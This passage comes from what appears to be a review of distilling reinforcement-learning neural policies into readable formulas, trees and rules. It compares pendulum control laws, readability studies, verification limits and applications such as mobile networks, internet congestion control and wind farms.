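No cart-pole tree with a near-maximal return passed verification for the full 200 steps, and one passed for only 27. König and colleagues take this as evidence that return is a poor guide to safety. That may be true, but a tree can fail verification without being unsafe. The boxes contain some states that the system can never reach, and this excess grows with every step, so the verifier can reject a tree that would never drop the pole. Some attempts also ran out of memory before producing a result.

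### When the proof is about a copy

A proof about a symbolic copy doesn't automatically apply to the network. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) used decision trees to copy networks that steer teams of five to seven simulated drones. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9 percent of recorded states. They met 16 of 18 requirements when checked with PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a system with a finite number of states. The estimated chance of a collision was 0.3 percent, below the limit of 1 percent.

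The calculation treats the drones' world as a grid of 20 by 20 cells and checks the drones in pairs. It models the rest of the team using behaviour estimated from 1,000 recorded runs, so the 0.3 percent is an estimate, not a guaranteed upper limit. Farooq and Iqbal also simulated the original networks, and the safety results differed by less than 0.6 percentage points, which is reassuring about typical flights. But the networks and trees disagree in about one state in fifty. If those states include the moments just before a collision, a proof about the trees would not show what the networks do there.

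## Reading the formula and judging what it explains

Three research groups have published pendulum formulas short enough to compare term by term. Here, $c$ is $\cos\theta$, $s$ is $\sin\theta$ and $\omega$ is the angular velocity. The value of $c$ is 1 when the pendulum is at the top and −1 when it is at the bottom.

- ESPL, which Guo and colleagues ran without a teacher: $-(8.11\,sc + 1.79\,\omega c + 1.18\,s + 0.26\,\omega)$
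- The gradient-tuned formula of Cyranka and colleagues, which began as a copy of a network: $-(8.04\,sc + 2.50\,\omega c + 0.69\,s)$
- Their CMA-ES version: $-(8.39\,sc + 2.09\,\omega c) + 0.24\,s$
- DSP: $-7.08\,s - (13.39\,s + 3.12\,\omega)/c + 0.27$

The first formula's output needs a correction before its size can be compared with the other three. Guo and colleagues pass it through a hyperbolic tangent to keep it within limits, while the pendulum simulator cuts off the others at ±2. The tangent keeps the sign but changes the strength. If the software then scales the result to the motor's range, an output of −0.92 becomes a torque of about −1.45.

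### Braking at the top, pumping at the bottom

Near the top, $c$ is almost 1, and ESPL's formula becomes roughly $-9.3\,s - 2.1\,\omega$. If the rod leans to the positive side, the first term gives a negative torque that pushes it back. The second term opposes the rod's motion. The gradient-tuned formula becomes $-8.7\,s - 2.5\,\omega$, which does the same. Both are proportional-derivative controllers, like those in the robot-arm formulas.

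At the bottom, $c$ is −1, and the two formulas become $6.9\,s + 1.5\,\omega$ and $7.3\,s + 2.5\,\omega$. At the lowest point, $s$ is zero, so only the velocity term remains, and the motor pushes in the direction the rod is already moving. This adds energy, because a motor's power is its torque times the angular velocity. On either side of the lowest point, the angle term pulls the rod back towards the bottom, like stronger gravity. It takes energy out as the rod rises and returns it as the rod falls, so its effect roughly cancels over a full swing, while the velocity term makes each swing higher than the last.

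In ESPL's formula, the sign of the bracket $4.27c + 0.62$ determines whether the motor pumps or brakes. The bracket reaches zero 98 degrees from the top, so the motor switches from pumping to braking while the rod is still about 8 degrees below the horizontal. In the other formulas, the velocity term changes sign exactly at the horizontal.

DSP's formula gives $-20.5\,s - 3.1\,\omega + 0.27$ near the top and $6.3\,s + 3.1\,\omega + 0.27$ at the bottom, so it also brakes near the top and pumps at the bottom. It divides by $c$ where the others multiply by it, but $c$ and $1/c$ have the same sign, and the motor's limit removes much of the difference in size. The constant $0.27$ nudges a rod that hangs motionless at the bottom, where the other three formulas give exactly zero.

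This table gives each formula's output before any limit applies.

| State | ESPL | Gradient-tuned | CMA-ES | DSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 radians from upright, at rest | −0.92 | −0.87 | −0.81 | −1.78 |
| Upright, moving at 1 rad/s | −2.05 | −2.50 | −2.09 | −2.85 |
| At the bottom, moving at 1 rad/s | 1.53 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 3.39 |
| 30 degrees from the bottom, at rest | 2.92 | 3.13 | 3.75 | 4.46 |
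| 5 degrees below horizontal, at rest | −0.47 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 146 |

The formulas give the same direction in the first four rows but different directions in the last, where each is about to switch from one task to the other. A reader who saw only one formula might mistake its behaviour near the horizontal for a deliberate part of the strategy.

The coefficients also can't be compared directly, because their variables have different ranges. In ESPL's formula, the coefficient is 8.11 for the angle term and 1.79 for the velocity term, but $sc$ never exceeds 0.5, while $\omega$ can reach 8. The angle term therefore contributes at most about 4, and the velocity term up to 14.

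### Several formulas for one policy

Suppose a teacher keeps the rod within ten degrees of upright in all the recordings. Then $c$ is never below 0.985, and these three rules differ by at most about 3 percent:

$$-8s - 2\omega, \qquad -(8s + 2\omega)\,c, \qquad -(8s + 2\omega)/c$$

A search that penalises complexity will pick the first formula. At the bottom, that formula's velocity term brakes the rod, so the rod may never get up, whereas the other two formulas add energy. The recordings support all three equally well, but the search reports only one. Anyone interpreting that formula should therefore look at the others with nearly the same error and trust only what they all share.

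Correlated inputs cause a similar problem, because one can stand in for another. In the boosted trees that Acero and Li fitted to a pacing robot, four different inputs rank first for the hips, apparently one for each leg: the hip's previous action, the hip's speed, the height of a foot, and a counter tied to the gait cycle. The legs may work differently, but it is at least as likely that these inputs rise and fall together during a regular gait, so each model could use whichever fit slightly better.

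### The network or the task?

The formulas of Cyranka and colleagues started from a network's actions, but ESPL found almost the same rule without a network to copy. Its coefficient of 8.11 for $sc$ falls between their 8.04 and 8.39. The formulas may therefore not describe a strategy particular to that network. As with the cart-pole formulas of Hein and colleagues, the simplest explanation is that the task requires this rule, because with such a weak motor, any successful controller has to add energy low down and remove it near the top.

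The distilled formulas took only their form from the network's actions, within a limit of nine operators. Their final constants came from tuning on the reward. The two tuned versions have the same form, so they probably started from the same regression and shouldn't count as independent evidence. Their smallest term has opposite signs in the two versions ($-0.69\,s$ and $+0.24\,s$), so little should be read into it.

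A formula can describe both the task and the network, because a good network must also pump and brake. One could separate the two by measuring how closely ESPL's formula matches the actions of the network that Cyranka and colleagues trained. If it matched as closely as the distilled formula, distillation would have revealed nothing specific to that network. One could also distil several networks trained from different random starting parameters. If their formulas differed more than formulas from repeated searches on a single network do, the differences would describe the individual networks.

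Guo and colleagues have some evidence that a formula's structure depends on the task. Their generator produced formulas for ten versions of each of several tasks. For cart-poles with different motors and pole lengths, the formulas used 3.06 connections on average, and 3.0 of these appeared in at least 90 percent of the policies. For half-cheetahs with different target speeds, where the reward itself changes, only 18.5 of 27 connections were that common. But the same trained generator produced all ten formulas for each task, so some of the similarity comes from the generator.

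### Predicting the actions and explaining the computation

Most researchers in this field make claims about behaviour. Dutta and colleagues value symbolic regression because it can uncover "an interpretable input-output mapping". Dispoto and colleagues want to know which patterns an agent has learned and how much each input matters. A reader can use a formula to answer such questions if it has high fidelity on the states of interest.

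Li and colleagues claim more, arguing that fidelity is crucial for capturing a network's "underlying decision-making logic" and that their formulas provide "mechanistic insights into policy behavior and training dynamics". They presented the work at a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs.

If a formula matches a network everywhere, it rules out every mechanism that would produce different actions. Formulas fitted at several points in training could also show when the network begins to respond to an input. But both kinds of evidence describe the network's behavior rather than how it computes its actions.

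The two ways of writing ESPL's pendulum formula show the difference. The original form first computes $1.9s + 0.42\omega$ and then multiplies it by the other bracket. The expanded form gives the same torque without computing that sum. Because their outputs are identical, a network's actions can't be used to determine which version it computes. It may compute neither. If its units replace negative values with zero, it can only approximate the product of $s$ and $c$ with many flat pieces.

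To support a claim about mechanism, a researcher would have to look inside the network, find a combination of unit outputs that tracks $1.9s + 0.42\omega$, and change that combination while leaving everything else alone. If the torque then changes as the formula predicts, part of the formula corresponds to part of the network. Fitting a formula to a single layer, as SymTorch allows, also gets closer to the mechanism because each formula covers a shorter stretch of the computation, but the same ambiguity remains within the layer.

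Acero and Li give a different reason to expect simple copies. They note that networks for walking robots usually have only two to five hidden layers, and they take this as a sign that the mapping from observations to actions could have a simpler form. The number of layers is weak evidence, because even one wide layer can represent a very complicated function. The success of Acero and Li's additive models is better evidence that these particular mappings are simple, but it doesn't show how the networks compute them.

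Knowing the behaviour is enough for many purposes. DSP's cart-pole formula has no term for the cart's position, so a reader can predict that the cart may drift. Kohler and colleagues built their editable tree programs partly so that people could detect and correct misaligned goals in this way. But editing the tree does not correct the original network, so the fault remains if that network stays in use.

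### From a lander to a hopping leg

A formula with a logarithm can still be readable. For LunarLander, ESPL sets the main engine to

$$(0.14 - 2.57\,v)\,(0.48 - 0.68\log(0.5\,h)) - 1.44$$

where $h$ is the height and $v$ the vertical velocity, which is negative when the craft falls. The engine fires only if the result is positive. In the simulator's units, a craft that falls at 0.5 starts its engine at a height of about 0.92, and one that falls at 0.2 waits until about 0.16. This confirms the explanation by Guo and colleagues that the engine counteracts downward motion when the craft is low, and it adds that a faster fall triggers the engine earlier.

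ESPL's Hopper policy takes more work. The first of its three formulas is

$$-0.32\,s_{12} - 1.46\,s_8 - 0.83\,s_{10} - 0.11\sin(\dots) - 0.92$$

The sine contains three inputs but contributes at most 0.11, so a reader can ignore it at first. If the inputs follow PyBullet's usual order, $s_8$ is the pitch of the torso, and $s_{10}$ and $s_{12}$ are the speeds of the hip and knee. In that case, the rule mostly responds to the torso's pitch and damps the motion of those two joints.

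The third formula, presumably for the foot, is a fraction with an exponential in both the numerator and the denominator. The exponent is a product of two brackets that together contain four inputs. One way to read the formula is to look at the extremes of the exponent. When the exponent is very negative, both exponentials approach zero and the output is about $4.9\,s_1 - 1.2$, where $s_1$ is the height of the torso relative to its start. When the exponent reaches its upper limit of 4, the output is about $0.83 - 2.5\,s_1$. The formula therefore switches smoothly between two straight-line rules, which a program would have shown as an if-statement but which can be hard to see in a short expression like this one. For $s_1$ near zero, the switch reverses the direction of the torque. This might separate the phases of a hop, but only a recording of the robot in motion could confirm it.

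### Asking people

Guo and colleagues asked ten researchers to rate the formulas from ESPL and DSP on a scale from zero, for a policy as opaque as a neural network, to five, for one that a person could have designed. The raters had up to 20 minutes for each policy and judged whether they could see what the decisions depended on and how the actions related to the state.

Guo and colleagues report the average length per action, and this table multiplies it by the number of actions. They appear to count an input and its coefficient as one symbol, which is why the pendulum formula has a length of 7 here but a complexity of 14 by the count at the start of the report.

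| Task | ESPL: total length | ESPL: rating | DSP: total length | DSP: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 5.0 | 3 | 5.0 |
| MountainCar | 6 | 5.0 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Pendulum | 7 | 4.5 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Double pendulum on a cart | 15 | 4.1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Pendulum swing-up on a cart | 13 | 4.3 | 19 | 4.2 |
| LunarLander | 33 | 3.9 | 13 | 4.0 |
| Hopper | 74 | 2.6 | 36 | 3.1 |
| BipedalWalker | 68 | 3.1 | 50 | 3.2 |

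The ratings fall almost steadily as total length rises, while length per action predicts them less well. DSP's swing-up formula has 19 symbols and a rating of 4.2, while its Hopper formulas average 12 symbols each and have a rating of 3.1. A short formula for each joint doesn't guarantee a readable policy, because a reader of the Hopper policy has to understand three formulas and how the joints affect one another.

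The study collected the raters' opinions but did not test whether they could predict an action or find a fault. It also can't show that formulas are more readable than networks, because the instructions had already assigned networks a zero. With ten raters and no published spread, the difference between 2.6 and 3.1 on Hopper could easily be due to chance.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) cites three user studies from 2010 and 2011 in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models built on equations. The studies tested classification models, such as those that predict what a protein does, so the result may not apply to an engineer who reads a control law every day.

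### Measuring readability without people

User studies are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues propose two substitute measures. Both build on *simulatability*, Zachary Lipton's term in a 2018 essay for how easily a person can work through a model. The time a computer needs to choose one action stands in for the effort of doing so by hand, and the program's size in bytes stands in for the effort of reading the whole policy. These measures can differ a lot for a tree because each decision follows only one branch.

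To compare policies fairly, the researchers first "unfold" each one into plain Python that performs one operation at a time. A linear policy for the mountain car, normally a single library call, becomes three weighted sums and two comparisons. Without this step, policies of the same type got nearly the same measurements whatever their size, because fast library routines hid the differences.

They trained about 40,000 copies of existing networks on 16 environments, from the pendulum to Atari games with object coordinates. The copies were linear policies, ordinary decision trees, trees that test weighted sums of inputs, and small neural networks with two layers of 2 to 16 units. They then re-ran the best policy of each type for 100 episodes on the same processor.

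No type of policy was best in every case. Trees were more readable than networks when readability was measured by calculation time, but when it was measured by program size, a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The best compromise between readability and return was a small network on LunarLander and a tree on Pong. Simpler policies did not always score worse. On LunarLander, for example, the return fell only once the policies became very simple. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be, accounting for 81 percent of the predictive importance for calculation time and 36 percent for program size.

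Kohler and colleagues say that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the two measures disagree about trees and networks, so one of them would probably match people's judgments either way. In a second check, the time needed to verify a network grew roughly exponentially as the measures got worse, but this check covered only networks and used randomly generated questions.

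They also didn't test formulas from symbolic regression. On the pendulum, the measures would correctly rate ESPL's formula as easier to understand with its brackets (seven operations) than when expanded (ten). But DSP's formula also takes seven operations, although its division makes it harder to follow near the horizontal. Replacing the name `s[7]` with `torso_pitch` would help any reader, but it makes the program longer, so a measure based on size would rate it as less readable.

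Neither measure depends on the original network, so a tiny program that ignores most of what the network does would get an excellent score. A claim to have explained a network therefore needs a fidelity measurement too.

### Is a formula with 90 nodes readable?

Acero and Li limited each of their robot's formulas to 90 nodes, including constants. Counted the same way, the three Hopper formulas from ESPL have about 30, 40 and 61 nodes. Ten researchers rated the Hopper policy 2.6 out of 5. Twelve formulas at the 90-node limit would be about eight times as long in total as the three Hopper formulas.

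A formula's form matters as much as its number of nodes. A person can read a 90-node weighted sum as a list, one weight at a time. Hopper's 61-node formula is shorter but harder to read, because the effect of each input depends on several others. A limit on complexity doesn't account for this difference. Limiting how many inputs may interact would protect readability better, and the additive models in the same study already have such a limit.

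A person could still calculate the output of any of these formulas by hand. One with 90 nodes needs around 45 operations. At ten seconds each, that takes seven or eight minutes per joint, or about an hour and a half for all twelve. This would check only one of the 50 actions the robot takes every second, and the controller being checked can't make the robot walk on its own.

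## Why most demonstrations are small control problems

Most of the symbolic policies described so far control small simulated machines, but there are exceptions. In *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Lu, Yan and colleagues used formulas and rules to run parts of a mobile phone network. In *Symbolic Distillation for Learned TCP Congestion Control* (2022), Sharan, Zheng and colleagues used short programs to set how fast computers send data over a shared link. Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues copied a controller for an offshore wind farm in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026). The largest robot in this group is a simulated humanoid, which Kresse and Lampert controlled with a circuit of logic gates in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (2025).

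The table compares these with the main results from earlier sections. A choice from a list counts as one action.

| Task | Work | Inputs | Actions | Symbolic policy | Matched the network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Kubalík and colleagues | 2 | 1 | Formula | Yes (the teacher was a table) |
| Pendulum | Guo and colleagues | 3 | 1 | Formula | Yes |
| Internet congestion | Sharan and colleagues | 3, with recent history | 1 | Four branching programs | Yes |
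| Cart-pole | Guo and colleagues | 4 | 1 | Formula | Yes |
| Wind farm | Bruninx and colleagues | 5 | 1 | Additive model | Nearly |
| Acrobot | *BASIL* | 6 | 1 | Three rules | Yes (−75 against −94) |
| LunarLander | Guo and colleagues | 8 | 2 | Formulas | Yes |
| Sharing radio capacity | Lu and colleagues | 12 per phone, reduced to 4 | 3 | Formulas | No, 78% of its reward |
| Hopper | Guo and colleagues | 15 | 3 | Formulas | Below five of seven networks |
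| Half-cheetah | Kohler and colleagues | 17 | 6 | Small tree | Yes |
| Switching phones between cells | Lu and colleagues | 19, reduced to 5 | 1 | Rules | No, 87% of its reward |
| BipedalWalker | Guo and colleagues | 24 | 4 | Formulas | Yes |
| Racing car | Verma and colleagues | 29 | 2 | Program | No, 13 to 45% slower |
| Four-legged robot | Acero and Li | At least 36 | 12 | Formulas | No |
| Humanoid | Kresse and Lampert | Over 300 | 17 | Logic circuit | Roughly |
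| 128-legged walker | Fransen and colleagues | 655 | 256 | Two shared formulas | Yes |
| Atari games | Luo and colleagues | Up to 2,048 | 1 | Long equations | Yes |

Of the seven tasks with at most eight inputs, the symbolic policy matched the original controller on six and came close on the other, the wind farm. It matched the controller on five of the ten larger tasks. These counts support the claim that most successes are on small tasks, but they aren't success rates because they come from a selection of published results.

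The three largest successes also needed something other than a short formula for each action. The humanoid's controller is a circuit; a person can see which inputs affect its decisions but would not read it line by line. The 128 legs share two formulas, and the equations for Atari are long. BipedalWalker is the largest system in the table on which separate short formulas matched a network.

Replication can still fail on small tasks. Formulas fitted once to a network's actions failed on both the pendulum and an eight-input version of Pong.

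### A mobile phone network

Base stations record dozens of measurements, such as each phone's signal quality and data rate. In an open radio access network, outside software can read these measurements and change the stations' settings. Lu and colleagues trained one neural network to divide a cell's capacity among three kinds of traffic (high-speed data, urgent messages and data from small devices) and another to decide when a phone should switch to a neighbouring cell.

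Their method, DeRAN, doesn't search for formulas over the raw measurements. Experts first define a few concepts, such as the load on the neighbouring cell, and list the measurements that belong to each. Small neural networks then turn each list into a number between 0 and 1. They learn to do this by making a weighted sum of the concepts reproduce the teacher's outputs. Finally, the formula generator of Petersen and colleagues searches for one formula per kind of traffic, scoring each by its fit to the teacher. The result for fast data was

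$$z = \log(1 + c_0) + 1.32\,c_3 + 0.62\,c_0 c_3 - 1.86\,c_2 - 0.45\,c_1$$

where $c_0$ is the demand for fast data, $c_1$ the stress on urgent traffic, $c_2$ the load and $c_3$ the signal quality. A higher $z$ means a larger share. Fast data therefore gets more capacity when demand is high and the signal is good, and less when the other traffic needs it. The names still need checking. The paper's list of measurements describes one of the two behind $c_1$ as a delay, but its discussion calls the same measurement an error rate.

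The method produced three rules for switching cells. One moves a phone when its service is poor and the neighbouring cell has a signal above 0.63 and a load below 0.42. The earlier rules already cover any phone whose neighbour is lightly loaded and clearly stronger, so this one applies only when the current cell has a signal above 0.51. A reader can work out from the rules alone that it moves phones with a good signal but poor service.

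Lu and colleagues also replaced parts of the method one at a time. The scores are percentages of the teacher's reward.

| Version | Sharing capacity | Switching cells |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78 | 87 |
| Raw measurements instead of concepts | 58 | 54 |
| Weighted sum instead of formulas or rules | 74 | 79 |
| Neural network instead of formulas or rules | 87 | 87 |

For sharing capacity, the concepts add 20 points, and the formula search adds only 4 points over a plain weighted sum. The percentages for switching cells are harder to interpret because the reward for that task, as defined, consists only of penalties, yet the reported scores are positive. The scores must have been rescaled, and the 87 percent depends on how that was done.

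A safety layer can override the formulas' actions. It corrects shares that break a limit, and when a small network predicts poor service, it repeats a stored action that worked in a similar situation. Auditing only the formulas would miss these overrides. With the formulas, phones fell short of their target data rate 3.6 percent of the time with the safety layer and 17.6 percent without it, compared with 7.4 percent under the teacher, which had no such layer.

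DeRAN ran on a live system with commercial radio equipment and 14 phones inside a building. The traffic was artificial, and each run lasted about 83 minutes (10,000 decisions at half-second intervals). The test is stronger evidence than a simulation, but it did not use an operator's network with paying customers.

### Internet congestion

When computers send more data through a link than it can carry, packets wait in a queue and some are lost. Each sender has to guess from indirect signs whether to slow down. Sharan and colleagues copied Aurora, a neural network that makes this decision from three signals: how fast the delay is growing, how the delay compares with the lowest seen so far, and how many packets go out for each one acknowledged. These inputs were already few and meaningful, although the network also received their recent history.

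Genetic programming fitted a branching program to Aurora's recorded decisions. The program raises the sending rate while all three signals are steady, slows the increase when the delay starts to grow, and cuts the rate if congestion gets worse. It also stores a flag for whether it is recovering from an overload. A longer history could have served the same purpose, but the number of possible expressions grows exponentially with the history's length, and Sharan and colleagues say the search soon becomes infeasible.

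No single program suited every kind of link, so the researchers divided network conditions into four ranges, trained a separate teacher for each, and copied each teacher as a program. A simple classifier chooses which program to use. The errors below are mean squared differences from the ideal rate.

| Controller | Link with random losses | Link with changing capacity | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
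| Aurora | 26.3 | 53.2 | 864 µs |
| One program | 7.3 | 85.0 | 23 µs |
| Four programs | 4.1 | 43.8 | 37 µs |

The time saved is useful because congestion control normally runs inside the operating system and has to react quickly. The gain in accuracy is less certain. On the link with losses, the total reported for each controller is 26 times its average, so the figures seem to come from a single 25-second trace. The four programs also had four specialised teachers, while Aurora was one network for all conditions, so four specialised networks with the same classifier would be a fairer comparison.

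Sharan and colleagues suggest that the symbolic form itself helps a policy generalise. They copied Aurora, whose average return was 832, into a network half its size, which averaged 641. They then copied the smaller network into a program, which averaged 687, better than the network it was copied from but still well below Aurora.

All of these tests used a simulator or an emulator, which runs real networking software over artificial links. None used the public internet.

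### An offshore wind farm

European grid operators charge or pay electricity producers for deviating from their schedules, depending on whether the deviation helps balance the grid. Producers learn the price only after each 15-minute period ends. Bruninx and colleagues trained a network to choose how far a wind farm should deviate, using five inputs: the latest price estimate, a forecast of the grid's imbalance, the farm's deviation so far, the error in its power forecast, and the minute within the period.

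The researchers copied the network with an additive model, like those that controlled the four-legged robot. The full model cut imbalance costs by 89 percent, close to the network's 93 percent. They then removed effects that an expert couldn't justify. For example, the full model increased output whenever the farm had already produced more than planned, even if the surplus came from a bad forecast. Without these effects, the model cut costs by 80 percent. This rose to 82 percent when they gave more weight to decisions where the network had earned much more than a simple price rule, although the fit to the network's actions stayed the same ($R^2$ = 0.57).

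Requiring a justification for each effect therefore led to a loss of several points, which counting symbols would not measure. The test used six months of data from a 370-megawatt Belgian wind farm, but the controller ran only in a simulator.

Even fewer of these demonstrations use physical machines. One of the value formulas of Kubalík and colleagues controlled a real pendulum, but this is as small a control problem as the simulated one.

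### Rules for larger tasks

A policy can also stay short if its rules decide less. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) use rules to choose among skills and a neural network to carry out each one. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, the rules are to surface if oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard, fight if an enemy is close, rescue a diver if one is available, and otherwise fight.

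These four rules contain four conditions, while an earlier method that wrote rules for individual movements needed 16 rules with 46 conditions. But the comparison leaves out the networks that steer and shoot. The rules show why the submarine surfaces, but not how it avoids a shark on the way.

The rules don't come from a trained policy either, so the method does not replicate a network as a program. A language model or a person writes the rules, and a person then checks and adjusts them. The method also receives a correct list of the objects on the screen. Still, it was more robust than a purely neural version with the same skills when the researchers removed all enemies from the Atari games. It also worked on Crafter, a larger game in which the player gathers resources and makes tools, so this division of labour may be a practical way to handle bigger tasks.

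*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from trained agents. The software searches for the shortest set of logical rules that accounts for recorded actions, using conditions that a person has defined. In one task, two robots carry shelves through a warehouse of 11 by 10 cells. After training, the rules reproduced at most about 30 percent of the robots' actions. Guessing among the four actions would reproduce about 25 percent, though the rules sometimes give no action.

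Even 30 percent may overstate how well the rules match the robot's behaviour, because the measure doesn't penalise rules for also allowing actions that the robot didn't take. A set of rules that allowed everything would score 100 percent. Scores were generally lower when Veronese and colleagues compared the rules with the agents' behaviour in a larger warehouse. This may be partly because, unless the compass directions in the rules are relative to the robot, the conditions don't include the direction it is facing, which determines where "forward" leads. The rules for picking up a shelf, which depends on a few clear conditions, transferred best. The researchers never used the rules to control the robots.

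The table at the start of this section contains no language-model agents or medical treatment policies. It covers only selected demonstrations, so their absence isn't evidence that nobody has tried. A language-model agent would be hard to replicate because it can receive thousands of words and produce almost any text in reply. The word in a given position has no fixed meaning, so a formula over the words would have the same problem as a formula over pixels.

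### Few inputs or short control laws?

Small tasks usually have a few named inputs, so the search has fewer formulas to try. DeRAN provides the best evidence that this matters. Lu and colleagues changed the inputs without changing the task, and the reward fell sharply.

The number of inputs may matter more to the search than their names. When Lu and colleagues let every concept draw on any measurement, so that its name no longer described it, the reward for sharing capacity fell only from 78 to about 76 percent, although service failures more than doubled. This evidence is weakened because the concepts were trained to reproduce the teacher's outputs and so already contained part of the answer. A cleaner test would add irrelevant inputs to the pendulum task and measure how quickly the search gets worse.

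Formulas may also do well on small machines because good control laws for simple mechanics are short. Separate searches, with and without a teacher, found nearly the same rule for the pendulum. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025), a language model wrote programs and an optimiser tuned their constants, producing controllers of fewer than 35 lines. The 128-legged walker has hundreds of inputs but identical legs, so it fits this explanation better than it fits the one about inputs.

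Distinguishing the two explanations requires a task with few inputs and no short solution. A chess ending with a king and rook against a king might work. Six coordinates describe the position, the rules are known exactly and simulation takes little compute, but perfect play probably requires many special cases. If short formulas fail there and succeed on large, regular machines, the length of the control law matters more than the number of inputs.

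### The cost of trying a formula

A search by reward has to run each candidate, which takes little time only in a fast simulator. DSP used two million episodes on the pendulum. On the mobile network, where decisions are half a second apart, two million 200-step episodes would take more than six years. Lu and colleagues add that trial and error would cause unacceptable service failures on a working network, so they score formulas against recorded decisions instead.

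This explains why researchers use imitation outside simulators, but not why they stay with small tasks, since fast simulators also exist for larger robots, including the four-legged one. A good test would be to repeat the search on that robot with a hundred times the computation. If it finds formulas that can control walking unaided, too little computation was the obstacle. If the results stop improving early, the cause is more likely to be the inputs or the length of the control law.

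### Proofs and habits

Researchers may also choose small systems because they can write down the equations and check stability. This fits papers that set out to prove something, such as those with proofs about pendulum orbits and cart-pole trees. But it doesn't seem to be the main reason, because the papers without proofs in the table don't use noticeably larger systems. Guo and colleagues, for example, used the same small tasks to compare returns.

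The habit of testing on the same tasks is easier to document. Guo and colleagues, for example, could reuse DSP's published scores only because they chose the same tasks. This habit explains why the pendulum keeps appearing, but not why formulas control it well.

Unpublished failures are harder to judge because nobody knows how many attempts researchers abandoned. Some failures do appear in print, such as the formulas for the four-legged robot and the small trees for Hopper. To test whether task size matters, a group could choose tasks of many sizes in advance and publish every result. If the success rate stayed level as the tasks grew, habit and selective reporting would explain most of the pattern, whereas a falling rate would mean that size itself matters.

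Among the newer applications, the copies for the mobile network and the wind farm performed worse than the neural networks they imitated, even though their designers chose the inputs carefully and had an incentive to publish a success. On most of the standard tasks in the table, formulas matched the neural networks. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that habit is probably not the only reason most demonstrations are small control problems.
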